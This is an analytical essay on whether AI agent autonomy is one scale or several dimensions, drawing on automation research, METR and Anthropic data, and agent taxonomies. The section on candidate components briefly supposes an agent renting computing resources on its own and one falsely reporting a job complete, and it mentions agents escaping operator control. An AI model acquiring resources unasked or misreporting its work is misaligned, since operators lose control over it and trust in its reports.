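# Measuring the autonomy of AI agents: one scale or several dimensions

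## What autonomy means and what would make its parts separable

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages. Its autonomy is, loosely, how much it can do, or does, without a person directing it. People often compare the autonomy of agents on a level scale, an ordered list of grades in which each grade stands for more autonomy than the one below. A level scale treats autonomy as one quantity, whereas a profile gives a separate score for each dimension of autonomy. The choice between them depends on what "autonomy" covers and what it would take to show that its parts are separate.

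### Agents and scaffolds

"Agent" has no standard definition. *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word's use in AI to a 1973 paper and notes that by 1995 two researchers feared it would become "a noise term". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that companies still disagree about the definition. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", so every agent has some autonomy by definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, requires only that an AI system have tools with which it can act. This broader definition is the better starting point for measurement because it leaves open how autonomous any given agent is.

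A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies tools and memory and runs the model in a loop. The scaffold passes the task to the model, carries out the action the model requests and returns the result, repeating until the model finishes or reaches a limit. The choice of scaffold affects the score, so a measurement of autonomy applies to a model and a scaffold together. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the research organisation METR publishes its measurements of AI agents, describes how METR's staff choose a scaffold for each new model. Before the real test, they try the model on a small set of tasks, pick a suitable scaffold and adjust it to deal with spurious failures.

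### Capability, permission and exercise

An employee in a purchasing department may know the suppliers and contracts well enough to negotiate and sign one alone, but lack permission because company rules reserve signatures for the director. If the director lifts the rule and the employee, out of caution, still brings every contract to the director, the employee has both the ability and the permission to act alone but does not do so.

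The same three things can differ for agents. Autonomy capability is what an agent could do without human help if its operator let it. Permitted autonomy is what the operator allows it to do without human approval. Exercised autonomy is what it does in use without human involvement.

Much of the disagreement about how autonomous an agent is comes from people measuring different ones of these three. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, which is close to permitted autonomy. They argue that developers can set it separately from capability, and they illustrate this with an imaginary agent whose model, tools and task stay fixed while its autonomy changes. Asked about the economic impact of generative AI, the agent at the lowest level leaves the planning to the user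 and offers search terms and summaries. Two levels up, it draws up the research plan and consults the user about direction. Their framework also allows an agent with limited capability to have high autonomy. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

Robotics researchers had drawn a similar distinction years earlier. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA did not fully use the early Mars rovers' capabilities for autonomous action because a failure would have cost too much. Instead, a large team of engineers managed the rovers closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The reverse error, which they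 call over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its competence warrants. Describing either error requires separate measures of capability and permission.

Exercised autonomy is the hardest of the three to attribute to an agent. Anthropic treats it as a characteristic of a deployment that depends on the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and how the product is designed. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requires the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn this requirement off. The same software can therefore exercise quite different amounts of autonomy for two users, and frequent pauses do not mean that the agent was unable to continue.

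### Four candidate components

Autonomy can mean what an agent is able to do on its own (capability), what it is allowed to do on its own (permission) or what it actually does on its own (exercise). Each can apply to several kinds of activity, four of which are the main candidates for separate measurement.

Task length is how long a piece of work the agent can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Correcting a spelling mistake on a web page takes a minute, while moving a firm's billing records to new software may take a week.

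Goal initiation is choosing what to pursue, as distinct from planning how to reach a given goal. An agent told to make a website load faster is planning when it decides to start by compressing the images. If it had no instructions about the website and began to redesign it, it would be initiating a goal. Bradshaw and colleagues cite some researchers who define autonomy as the self-generation of goals, and others who define it as independence from the physical environment or the social group.

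Resource acquisition is obtaining money, computing power, accounts or access that the agent did not start with. An agent that runs out of disk space might stop and report the problem, or it might open an account with a hosting company and rent more. Access matters even in routine work. When Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons why Claude Code stopped of its own accord, requests for missing credentials, tokens or access made up 12% of the total. This figure does not show whether the agent could have obtained those resources by itself.

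Error recovery is noticing an error and correcting it without human help. An agent copying customer records might find that the new table has fewer rows than the old one, trace the loss to a badly formatted date, and run the copy again. An agent weak in error recovery would report that the job was complete even though rows were missing.

Other divisions are possible. Bent proposes five dimensions of "agenticness". One is learning and adaptation, which is missing from the four above, and another is autonomy itself, treated as a single dimension. The number of parts autonomy has depends partly on how broadly one defines it.

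### Three durations

Task length is easy to misinterpret because "how long the agent can work" can refer to three different durations. Human task time is how long a skilled person takes to do the task, and is used to measure difficulty. Run time is how long the agent works on the task. Unattended time is how long the agent works before it stops or a person steps in.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a fault that would take a skilled programmer five hours. The agent works for twelve minutes and stops to ask for a password. It works for another twenty minutes and asks which of two repairs the developer prefers, then finishes after eight more minutes. The human task time is five hours, the run time is forty minutes, and the longest unattended stretch is twenty minutes.

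METR's time horizon, the best-known figure in this area, is the human task time at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR says it is not the length of time that agents can act autonomously. When agents succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions and often write in one attempt what a person would write in several.

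The gap between the durations can be very large. In early 2026 Anthropic set METR's estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, beside its own records of how long Claude Code worked unattended. Half of all turns, measured from when the agent started working to when it stopped, lasted less than about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned against comparing the numbers directly, since the time horizon measures task difficulty rather than elapsed time.

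The durations can move in opposite directions. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, so its run time and unattended time fall while its capability stays the same or improves. An agent can also run for weeks on easy work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or copies of a model could divide them up. By METR's standard, a long task is one that is hard to divide, such as debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes a new fault.

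### Three tests of separability

The debugging example also shows why the four components may not be separate. An agent that cannot recover from errors will not finish a long debugging job, so a test of task length is partly a test of recovery. "Separable" can mean three things here, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Two components differ in meaning if someone can describe, without contradiction, an agent that is high on one and low on the other. Applying this test requires only clear definitions. In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) applies it to task length and self-initiated behaviour, which he calls "orthogonal by construction" because an agent could finish very long tasks on instruction and do nothing without instruction. The argument shows that the two scores could diverge, but leaves open whether they do in any agent that people build.

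Two components are changeable one at a time if an experimenter can change either without changing the other. The criterion comes from experimental psychology. To divide a mental process into parts A and B, Sternberg (1999) required one factor that influences A but not B, and another that influences B but not A. For agents, the factors could be changes to the scaffold or to the training. Giving an agent a payment card might raise its score for resource acquisition without affecting its recovery from errors, while an automatic check after every action might improve its recovery from errors without affecting resource acquisition. Both results are needed to meet Sternberg's criterion. Each experiment must also be precise enough to show that the other component did not change, since a small, noisy experiment could miss a change.

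The experiment also needs suitable measures. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, distinguishes pure measures, each of which reflects one part of a process, from composite measures, which reflect the whole. Success on long tasks is a composite measure. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of a slip at each step of a task, and a single unrepaired slip ruins the task. If the agent never repairs a slip, it completes *n* steps with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls to one half at about 13 steps. If it repairs four slips in five, the chance of an unrepaired slip drops to 1% a step, and the probability of success, now 0.99ⁿ, falls to one half at about 69 steps. Better recovery alone makes the manageable task about five times as long. In this simplified case, an experimenter cannot change recovery without changing task length, but can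 change task length alone by lowering the rate of slips.

Two components are statistically independent across agents if knowing an agent's score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other. Testing this means scoring many agents on both and calculating how strongly the scores correlate. Separate scores can be justified without strict independence. *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022), a review of how researchers tell one measured trait from another, rejects a correlation of zero as the cutoff. Its criterion is that the correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough for the two measures to count as measuring distinct things.

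Random error in tests makes traits look more distinct than they are. The correction adjusts for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means a test has no random error. If two tests correlate at 0.60 and each has a reliability of 0.64, the corrected correlation is 0.60 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.94, so the tests may be measuring almost the same ability.

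Passing one of these tests does not imply passing another. A car's top speed and the strength of its brakes differ in meaning, and a mechanic can change the brakes alone, but the two are correlated across the cars on sale because manufacturers put strong brakes on fast cars. Two components can also be uncorrelated even when each factor that affects one also affects the other. Suppose that larger models are better at both recovering from errors and acquiring resources, while training for caution improves recovery and reduces acquisition. In a mixed sample of agents, the two effects could cancel and leave no correlation. Correlations also depend on which agents are in the sample, so a new way of building agents can change them even if the definitions stay the same.

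### Ranking two agents

The practical stakes appear when two agents have different strengths. Let agents A and B have the following scores out of ten.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task | 9 | 3 |
| Goal initiation | 2 | 6 |
| Resource acquisition | 1 | 7 |
| Error recovery | 4 | 6 |
| Average with equal weights | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Average with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

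Agent A might be a coding agent that completes large projects on request and does little else. Agent B handles only short jobs, but finds its own work and its own funds. Neither beats the other on all four components. B ranks as more autonomous if the components are weighted equally, and A does if task length gets most of the weight. If the other three components share the remaining weight equally, the ranking reverses when task length carries 40% of the total.

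Whether or not its designers mention weights, any single scale that ranks A against B must either fix how much task length makes up for a given lack of goal initiation or leave some components out. The right trade-off depends on the scale's purpose. A firm that wants large programming projects finished would care most about task length, while a security officer worried about an agent escaping its operator's control would look first at resource acquisition.

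Averaging also assumes that the numbers form at least an interval scale, on which equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. Subtraction requires the same. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), whose classification is still widely used, distinguishes this from an ordinal scale, on which the numbers convey only order and any relabelling that keeps the order is equally good. In a passage reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, Stevens wrote that a meaningful average requires "more than an ordinal assignment of numerals".

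Most grades of autonomy are ordinal. If the scores of A and B are too, someone could relabel the top score of 9 as 20 without changing the order on any component. A's equal-weight average would then rise from 4.0 to 6.75, and A would overtake B although neither agent had changed. Subtracting grades is also unreliable, because the step from grade 2 to grade 3 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. Presgraves averages seven grades, each from 0 to 5, into composite scores with two decimal places, though he regards the separate scores as the meaningful output. Some statisticians reject Stevens's restrictions, arguing that a statistical test works on numbers whatever their origin. Even if the arithmetic is allowed, the distances between grades remain unknown.

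Supporters of a single scale can reasonably argue that a buyer, insurer or regulator must eventually accept or reject an agent, and a profile leaves them to weigh the parts themselves. One number is easy to remember, compare and write into a rule. It is also justified if the parts rise together. Suppose agent C scores 4, 3, 2 and 5, and agent D scores 6, 5, 3 and 7. D ranks higher under any positive weights and any relabelling that keeps the order within each component. If every pair of agents compared this way, disputes over weights and intervals would not affect the ranking, and a profile would add little beyond how far apart the agents were. Rönkkö and Cho describe the corresponding statistical check, in which researchers merge two traits into one and see whether the simpler model fits the data equally well.

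A single scale of this kind depends on abilities rising together across existing agents, which studies can test directly. That pattern could hold for years and then fail for one new design, such as an agent that a developer trains heavily on long tasks but prevents from opening accounts or spending money.

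## What research on automation and robots found about levels of autonomy

Decades before anyone built an AI agent, engineers were ranking machines by how much they did without people. Most of this work belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Its researchers usually speak of a "level of automation", meaning how much of a job a person has handed over to a machine. This is closer to permitted autonomy than to autonomy capability. They began with a single scale, and several of them later split it into separate dimensions.

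### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up the best-known scale of autonomy levels while studying remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody could yet build a fully autonomous underwater robot, so engineers looked for ways to divide the work between operator and computer. With one system at MIT, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If it met strong resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, and the arm repeated the cycle. Once the nut came free, the arm put it in a box and the computer returned control to the operator.

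The ladder has ten levels, which most later authors give in a wording from 2000. In substance they are as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
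| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Different steps on the ladder change different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in whether the system waits for approval or acts unless the person objects, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person learns afterwards. A payment program that asks for approval before each transfer but never reports whether it went through is at level 5 by its approvals and at level 9 or 10 by its reporting. The ladder also leaves out how hard the job is. A thermostat that switches the heating on and off, and shows what it is doing only to someone who checks, is at level 8, higher than a program that plans a surgical operation and waits for the surgeon's approval,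 which is at level 5.

Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The ten levels are still in use. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) uses them to compare automated with autonomous systems, and counts level 7 and above as autonomous operation.

### A separate level for each function

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote the most influential revision, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. They divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Each function has its own level of automation, so a system has four levels instead of one.

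Suppose a hospital buys two machines. One watches patients for signs of infection, and the other delivers drugs.

| Function | Patient monitor | Drug pump |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: reads pulse and temperature continuously | Low: a nurse types in the readings |
| Analysing information | High: combines the readings into a diagnosis | Low: a doctor makes the diagnosis |
| Deciding | Low: a doctor chooses the treatment | Medium: proposes a dose for the nurse to approve |
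| Acting | Low: a nurse gives the drug | High: delivers the dose over several hours |

The monitor is more automated than the pump on two functions and less automated on the other two. Calling either machine "more automated" overall would require a rule for weighing automated diagnosis against automated drug delivery, and the model has none. The hospital could also change the automation of one function without changing the others, for instance by letting the pump start without the nurse's approval.

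These four functions don't correspond one-to-one with the four candidate components of an agent's autonomy. Recovering from an error can involve all four functions, since the machine has to detect the error, diagnose it, choose a remedy and apply it. The model doesn't include goal initiation, because a person has already decided what the system is for.

### Three axes for unmanned vehicles

In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought together engineers from the armed forces, other agencies and their contractors to agree on levels of autonomy for robotic vehicles on land, in the air and at sea. After 17 workshops, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) set out the group's results in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II*. They used a washing machine to illustrate the main difficulty. It needs nobody during a wash cycle, but this does not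 make it highly autonomous. ALFUS therefore measures mission complexity and environmental complexity as well as human independence.

Measures of human independence include how much of the mission an operator intervenes in, how much of the planning people do, and what kind of instruction the operator gives, from moving a single motor to assigning a whole mission. On the framework's scale of 0 to 10, a vehicle at level 1 needs an operator 66% to 95% of the time, and a vehicle at level 7 needs one 6% to 35% of the time.

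Mission complexity depends on factors such as the number of subtasks, the need to cooperate with other vehicles and the amount of replanning. For environmental complexity, the group proposed dividing the number of moves open to the vehicle by the number that would serve its purpose. On a flat, empty field every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If only one move in twenty avoids the rubble, the ratio is 20. The ratio doesn't capture some kinds of difficulty. It can be 1 for both a wide bridge and a narrow one, so the group added a separate grade for how tight the fit is.

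To combine the measurements, an evaluator breaks the mission into small tasks, scores each task on every metric, multiplies the scores by weights and averages the results level by level until each axis has one score. In an example from a reconnaissance mission, a subtask scores 6 on a metric with weight 1 and 8 on a metric with weight 1.2, which gives a composite of (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2, or 7.8. This formula can produce scores above the maximum. Two perfect scores of 10 would give 11, because the weights add up to more than 2. Huang and colleagues left open whether weights should add up to a fixed number and suggested using only zero and one for now, which means either leaving a metric out or including it.

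They also saw that averaging scores can be wrong. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings badly cannot carry out complex tactics, however well it scores on tactics, so in this case they recommended taking the lower of the two scores. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent whose poor error recovery limits the length of the tasks it can finish.

Adding the scores on the three axes raised the problem of trade-offs. Huang and colleagues gave the example of three designs that each total 15.

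| Design | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The second vehicle does simple jobs with little help, while the third does demanding jobs in easy surroundings. The group did not settle whether the shared total of 15 meant anything, and generally thought that a single index oversimplified. ALFUS used the term "autonomy level" only for human independence and treated the other two axes as context. People at the workshops often asked whether a fully autonomous ant has the same level of autonomy as a fully autonomous robotic vehicle. The ALFUS answer was awkward, because both might score the maximum on human independence and only the other axes would tell them apart.

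The axes also overlapped. A mission always takes place in some environment, so the group considered merging mission complexity and environmental complexity. Its members disagreed about whether human help makes a mission less complex. ALFUS is therefore better evidence that experts found one number inadequate than that autonomy has exactly three parts. In 2007 many of its scales were still undefined.

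### What the number for cars combines

According to the terminology volume, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* (Huang, 2004), the NIST group later formed a subcommittee of SAE, the engineering society that also publishes the best-known levels for cars. SAE's standard J3016 runs from level 0, no automation, to level 5, full automation. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) drew on such levels for their own scale for AI agents. They note that a car's level depends on where the system can drive, which parts of the driving it does and who acts as the fallback. Since driving includes both controlling the car and watching the road, each level combines four factors.

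| Level | Who controls steering and speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system cannot cope | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
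| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Everywhere a person could drive |

The single number works because the standard fixes the order in which responsibilities pass from driver to system. The system takes over control of the car first, then watching the road, then the fallback, so anyone who knows the level can read off the rest of the row. But the first three questions allow twelve combinations of answers, and the six levels cover only five. Some of the missing combinations make no sense, such as a system that takes over in an emergency without watching the road. Others exist in ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking, where the driver steers while the system watches for obstacles and brakes if needed. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the standard excludes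 emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance from its levels, although both affect the car's speed or steering.

A shuttle that follows one fixed route at walking pace, with nobody ready to take over, is at level 4 of driving automation. A car that drives itself on any motorway but needs a driver ready to take over is at level 3, even though it can handle far more roads and traffic.

The steps also differ in how much they affect people. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, a 2014 review, compared cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with automation that does all the driving. It found the two markedly different for the driver, who still has to watch the road with the first but can turn to other things with the second. The effects are also uncertain within a single level. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving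 on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier research on partial automation as mixed, with some studies finding about the same mental workload as in manual driving and others finding an unsuitable workload.

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) instead defines a level by the set of actions the automation can control. On this definition, one design is clearly more automated than another only if it can control every action the other can and at least one more.

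### The attack on levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop debating levels of autonomy. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* concluded that the many studies of levels the department had paid for did little to help designers. The board objected mainly that levels direct attention to the computer, when success depends on how computer and operator work together, and that they suggest a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. A drone may fly itself to an area, let the crew choose targets for its camera and then fly itself home. The board proposed that designers instead divide decisions between people and machines for each phase of a mission and each rank of the people involved.

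Bradshaw and colleagues continued this criticism in 2013 with a list of seven "deadly myths" about autonomous systems. The first is that autonomy has a single dimension, and the second is that levels give a sound scientific basis for planning the development of such systems. They rejected both because they distinguished self-sufficiency, what a machine can do without help, from self-directedness, how much freedom it has to act. A capable machine with little freedom and an incapable one with a lot could receive the same middling grade, although the first needs more freedom and the second needs less. They also objected to treating autonomy as a fixed property of a machine. Every machine is self-sufficient for some tasks in some situations but not for others, so a grade without a stated task and situation has no clear meaning.

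A related criticism is that on Sheridan and Verplank's levels, a machine can gain autonomy only if a person loses control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats machine autonomy and human control as separate dimensions and recommends designs that are high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself many times a second, while the photographer sees the result on the screen, can override any setting and decides when to take the picture.

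These arguments rest mostly on what autonomy means and on design experience. They show that a single level loses information, but not how much that loss matters for predicting how a system will perform.

### The defence of levels

Researchers debated this in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2018. David Kaber, who had helped to develop one of the later scales, opened the exchange by defending levels. As Jamieson and Skraaning report his position, he accepted that individual experiments conflict and that existing models may describe operators of complex systems badly. He still wanted to keep levels because they are handy and because human factors researchers have nothing better to offer designers. He proposed refining the levels and testing them on problems closer to those in real workplaces. He also cited SAE's adoption of levels for cars as evidence that they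 are useful.

Wickens, one of the three originators of the four-function model, also defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators, replied that the lack of an alternative is a poor reason to rely on a model that predicts badly. Their best evidence came from a working group on flight automation, which reported in 2013 that several airlines had begun by training pilots with a simple hierarchy of levels but concluded after some experience that the hierarchy did not exist. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off separately, in combinations that have no natural order. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots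 choose whatever combination suited the situation. In the terms of Sternberg's test, these functions can be changed one at a time, and pilots do so on every flight.

Their other example is weaker. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody said yes. That is weak evidence against levels. The adoption of the SAE levels is also weak evidence in their favor, since it shows only that carmakers and regulators wanted a common vocabulary. Kaber's case is much stronger for quick communication than for prediction.

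### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

The best test of prediction is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which Jamieson and Skraaning examined in their reply. It combined 18 experiments in which people did a task with at least two amounts of automation. The tasks included air traffic control, flying drones and running an industrial process. Some experimenters raised the level of automation within one function, and others automated a later function or more functions. Onnasch and colleagues called the result of all these changes the "degree of automation".

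They ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated, then ranked them again by how well people did. Conditions whose results did not differ significantly counted as tied. Kendall's tau, the correlation between the two rankings, runs from −1 (more automation always goes with a lower outcome) to +1 (more automation always goes with a higher one). The averages across experiments were as follows.

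| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people performed better while everything worked but worse when they suddenly had to take over. This was probably in part because they had lost situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what the system is doing and what will happen next. The result for workload was the least certain, because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and workload rose sharply with automation in two of the experiments.

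The harm after a failure seemed to depend on which function the designers had automated. Onnasch and colleagues separately analyzed six experiments that compared automating analysis with automating the decision. In these, the average correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. They concluded that people cope much worse with a failure when the machine has been choosing the actions for them. This would be important for any scale of levels, because it implies that one step matters far more than the others. But the evidence is slim, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure and the researchers made the comparison after seeing the main results.

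Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used other people, and in those four the correlations between the degree of automation and routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1. They added their own experiment with licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. More automation made no difference to routine performance or workload, and it improved situation awareness, the opposite of the average result. The degree of automation thus predicted little about professionals doing complex work. Almost nothing is known about whether professionals also avoid the harm after a failure, because only one of these five experiments measured it. That experiment found no effect.

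Even for simple tasks, the meta-analysis supports a single "degree of automation" only in a restricted sense. Onnasch and colleagues ranked one condition above another when it automated the same function to a higher level, automated a later function, or did both. They wrote that they could not rank a system with a high level of automation on an early function against one with a low level on a later function, as with the hospital's monitor and pump. None of the 18 experiments contained such a pair. The ranks also applied only within each experiment, so the second-most automated condition in a flight simulator may not be as automated as the second-most automated condition in a model factory. The results can help a designer who is adding automation to an existing system anticipate the trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure, but a buyer can't use them to rank two systems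 that automate different functions.

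## Taxonomies and levels proposed for AI agents

Since 2023, researchers and policy analysts have proposed at least a dozen schemes for describing how autonomous an AI agent is. Some use ordered levels, an approach human factors researchers had debated for decades. Others list properties instead, and a few combine the two. Nearly all of this work consists of definitions and worked examples, so it can show which components of autonomy differ in meaning but not whether they vary independently in real agents.

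### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues based their five levels on the user's role while the agent works, and named each level after that role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request with work the user plans | Controls the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
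| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Comments and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies passwords, resolves failures, approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

Neighbouring levels can differ only slightly. At level 3, an agent writing a report may ask the user what the report should be like. At level 4, it chooses a format itself and asks the user only to confirm it.

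Their central claim, that developers can set an agent's level separately from its capability, is true of permitted autonomy, since a developer can add or remove approval steps without changing the model. It is not true of autonomy capability, because an agent that fails most of its tasks will still fail most of them after a developer removes the approval steps.

The proposed test for assigning levels blurs this distinction because it measures how much help an agent needs, whereas the levels are defined by how much user involvement its designers built in. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at level 5. If not, a stand-in user starts approving and rejecting actions, as at level 4, then gives advice, as at level 3, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, an agent that succeeds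 on 60% of tasks alone and 85% with approvals is at level 4. If the developer swaps in a better model that succeeds on 82% of tasks alone, the agent moves to level 5, although nobody has changed how it interacts with its user.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts an organisation's own agents by risk, adopts all five of these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has a similar scale with four levels, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce. Depending on the level, the system only makes recommendations, acts once a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. All four levels describe how much say a person has over an action, so their order is clearer than in most such scales.

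### Levels for AGI, liability and code

In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to grade progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's. They rated autonomy on a separate scale from performance (how well a system does compared with skilled adults) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it handles). At level 0, people do everything. At levels 1 to 5, the AI is respectively a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an agent.

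Morris and colleagues name their levels after the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues name theirs after the user's, so the same word can have opposite meanings. At level 2 of the Morris scale, the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a person calls on it. At level 3 of the Feng scale, the user is the consultant and the AI leads.

In a summary of the paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that higher capability makes new ways of working with AI possible but does not determine which one people should choose. Capability therefore limits how much autonomy an AI can have, and people decide how much of that to allow based on considerations such as safety. However, the levels overlap. Level 2 covers an AI that takes on a substantive role only when a person invokes it, and level 4 covers an AI that leads the work while a person gives feedback. An agent that waits for instructions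 and then runs a whole project fits both, because level 2 describes who starts the work and level 4 describes who leads it.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a brief from interface, a European think tank, proposes five levels of autonomy to help courts decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. It models them on British law for self-driving cars, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the company behind the system while the car drives itself. An agent's level depends on how broad its functions are, whether the user or the agent decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools and environments.

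Users would generally be liable at levels 1 to 3, where they are clearly in charge, and less so at levels 4 and 5. In the brief's own summary, however, responsibility starts to shift at level 3. Even at level 5, Soder and colleagues would leave users with some responsibility, because people who could never be liable might deploy agents carelessly.

Courts have to reach a verdict, which is a good reason to have levels, but the three criteria can conflict. An agent that only pays invoices, but decides when to pay them and has unrestricted web access, is low on the first criterion and high on the other two. Giving it one level means deciding which criterion matters most.

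The levels in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) depend on both how much input the user gives and how much code the developers write. Both fall as the level rises, but one can be low while the other is high. A payroll program can run thousands of lines of fixed code without user input, while a chatbot with very little code around its model needs a user's message at every turn.

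### Lists of properties

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, took the other approach. Instead of defining an agent, they named four properties that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
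- Goal-directedness is how far it behaves as if it had a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions over a long period.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the summary. A more agentic system does all three when given only the subject.

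Chan and colleagues preferred "agency" to "autonomy" because they thought "autonomy" combined distinct phenomena. In their scheme, autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact but overlaps with the other three properties. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, which makes them highly autonomous by a common definition in robotics. Yet they affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues say the robots lack agency. Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, which Chan and colleagues quote, defines autonomy differently, so that an agent lacks it to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning.

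*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agents, uses the four properties as a loose working definition. Its compilers chose not to decide among the competing definitions of "agent".

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides "agenticness" into four components. Goal complexity is how hard the agent's goals would be for a person and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. Environmental complexity covers how many subject areas, people and tools are involved and how long the agent has to operate. Adaptability is how well the agent reacts to the unexpected, and independent execution is how reliably it reaches its goals with limited supervision.

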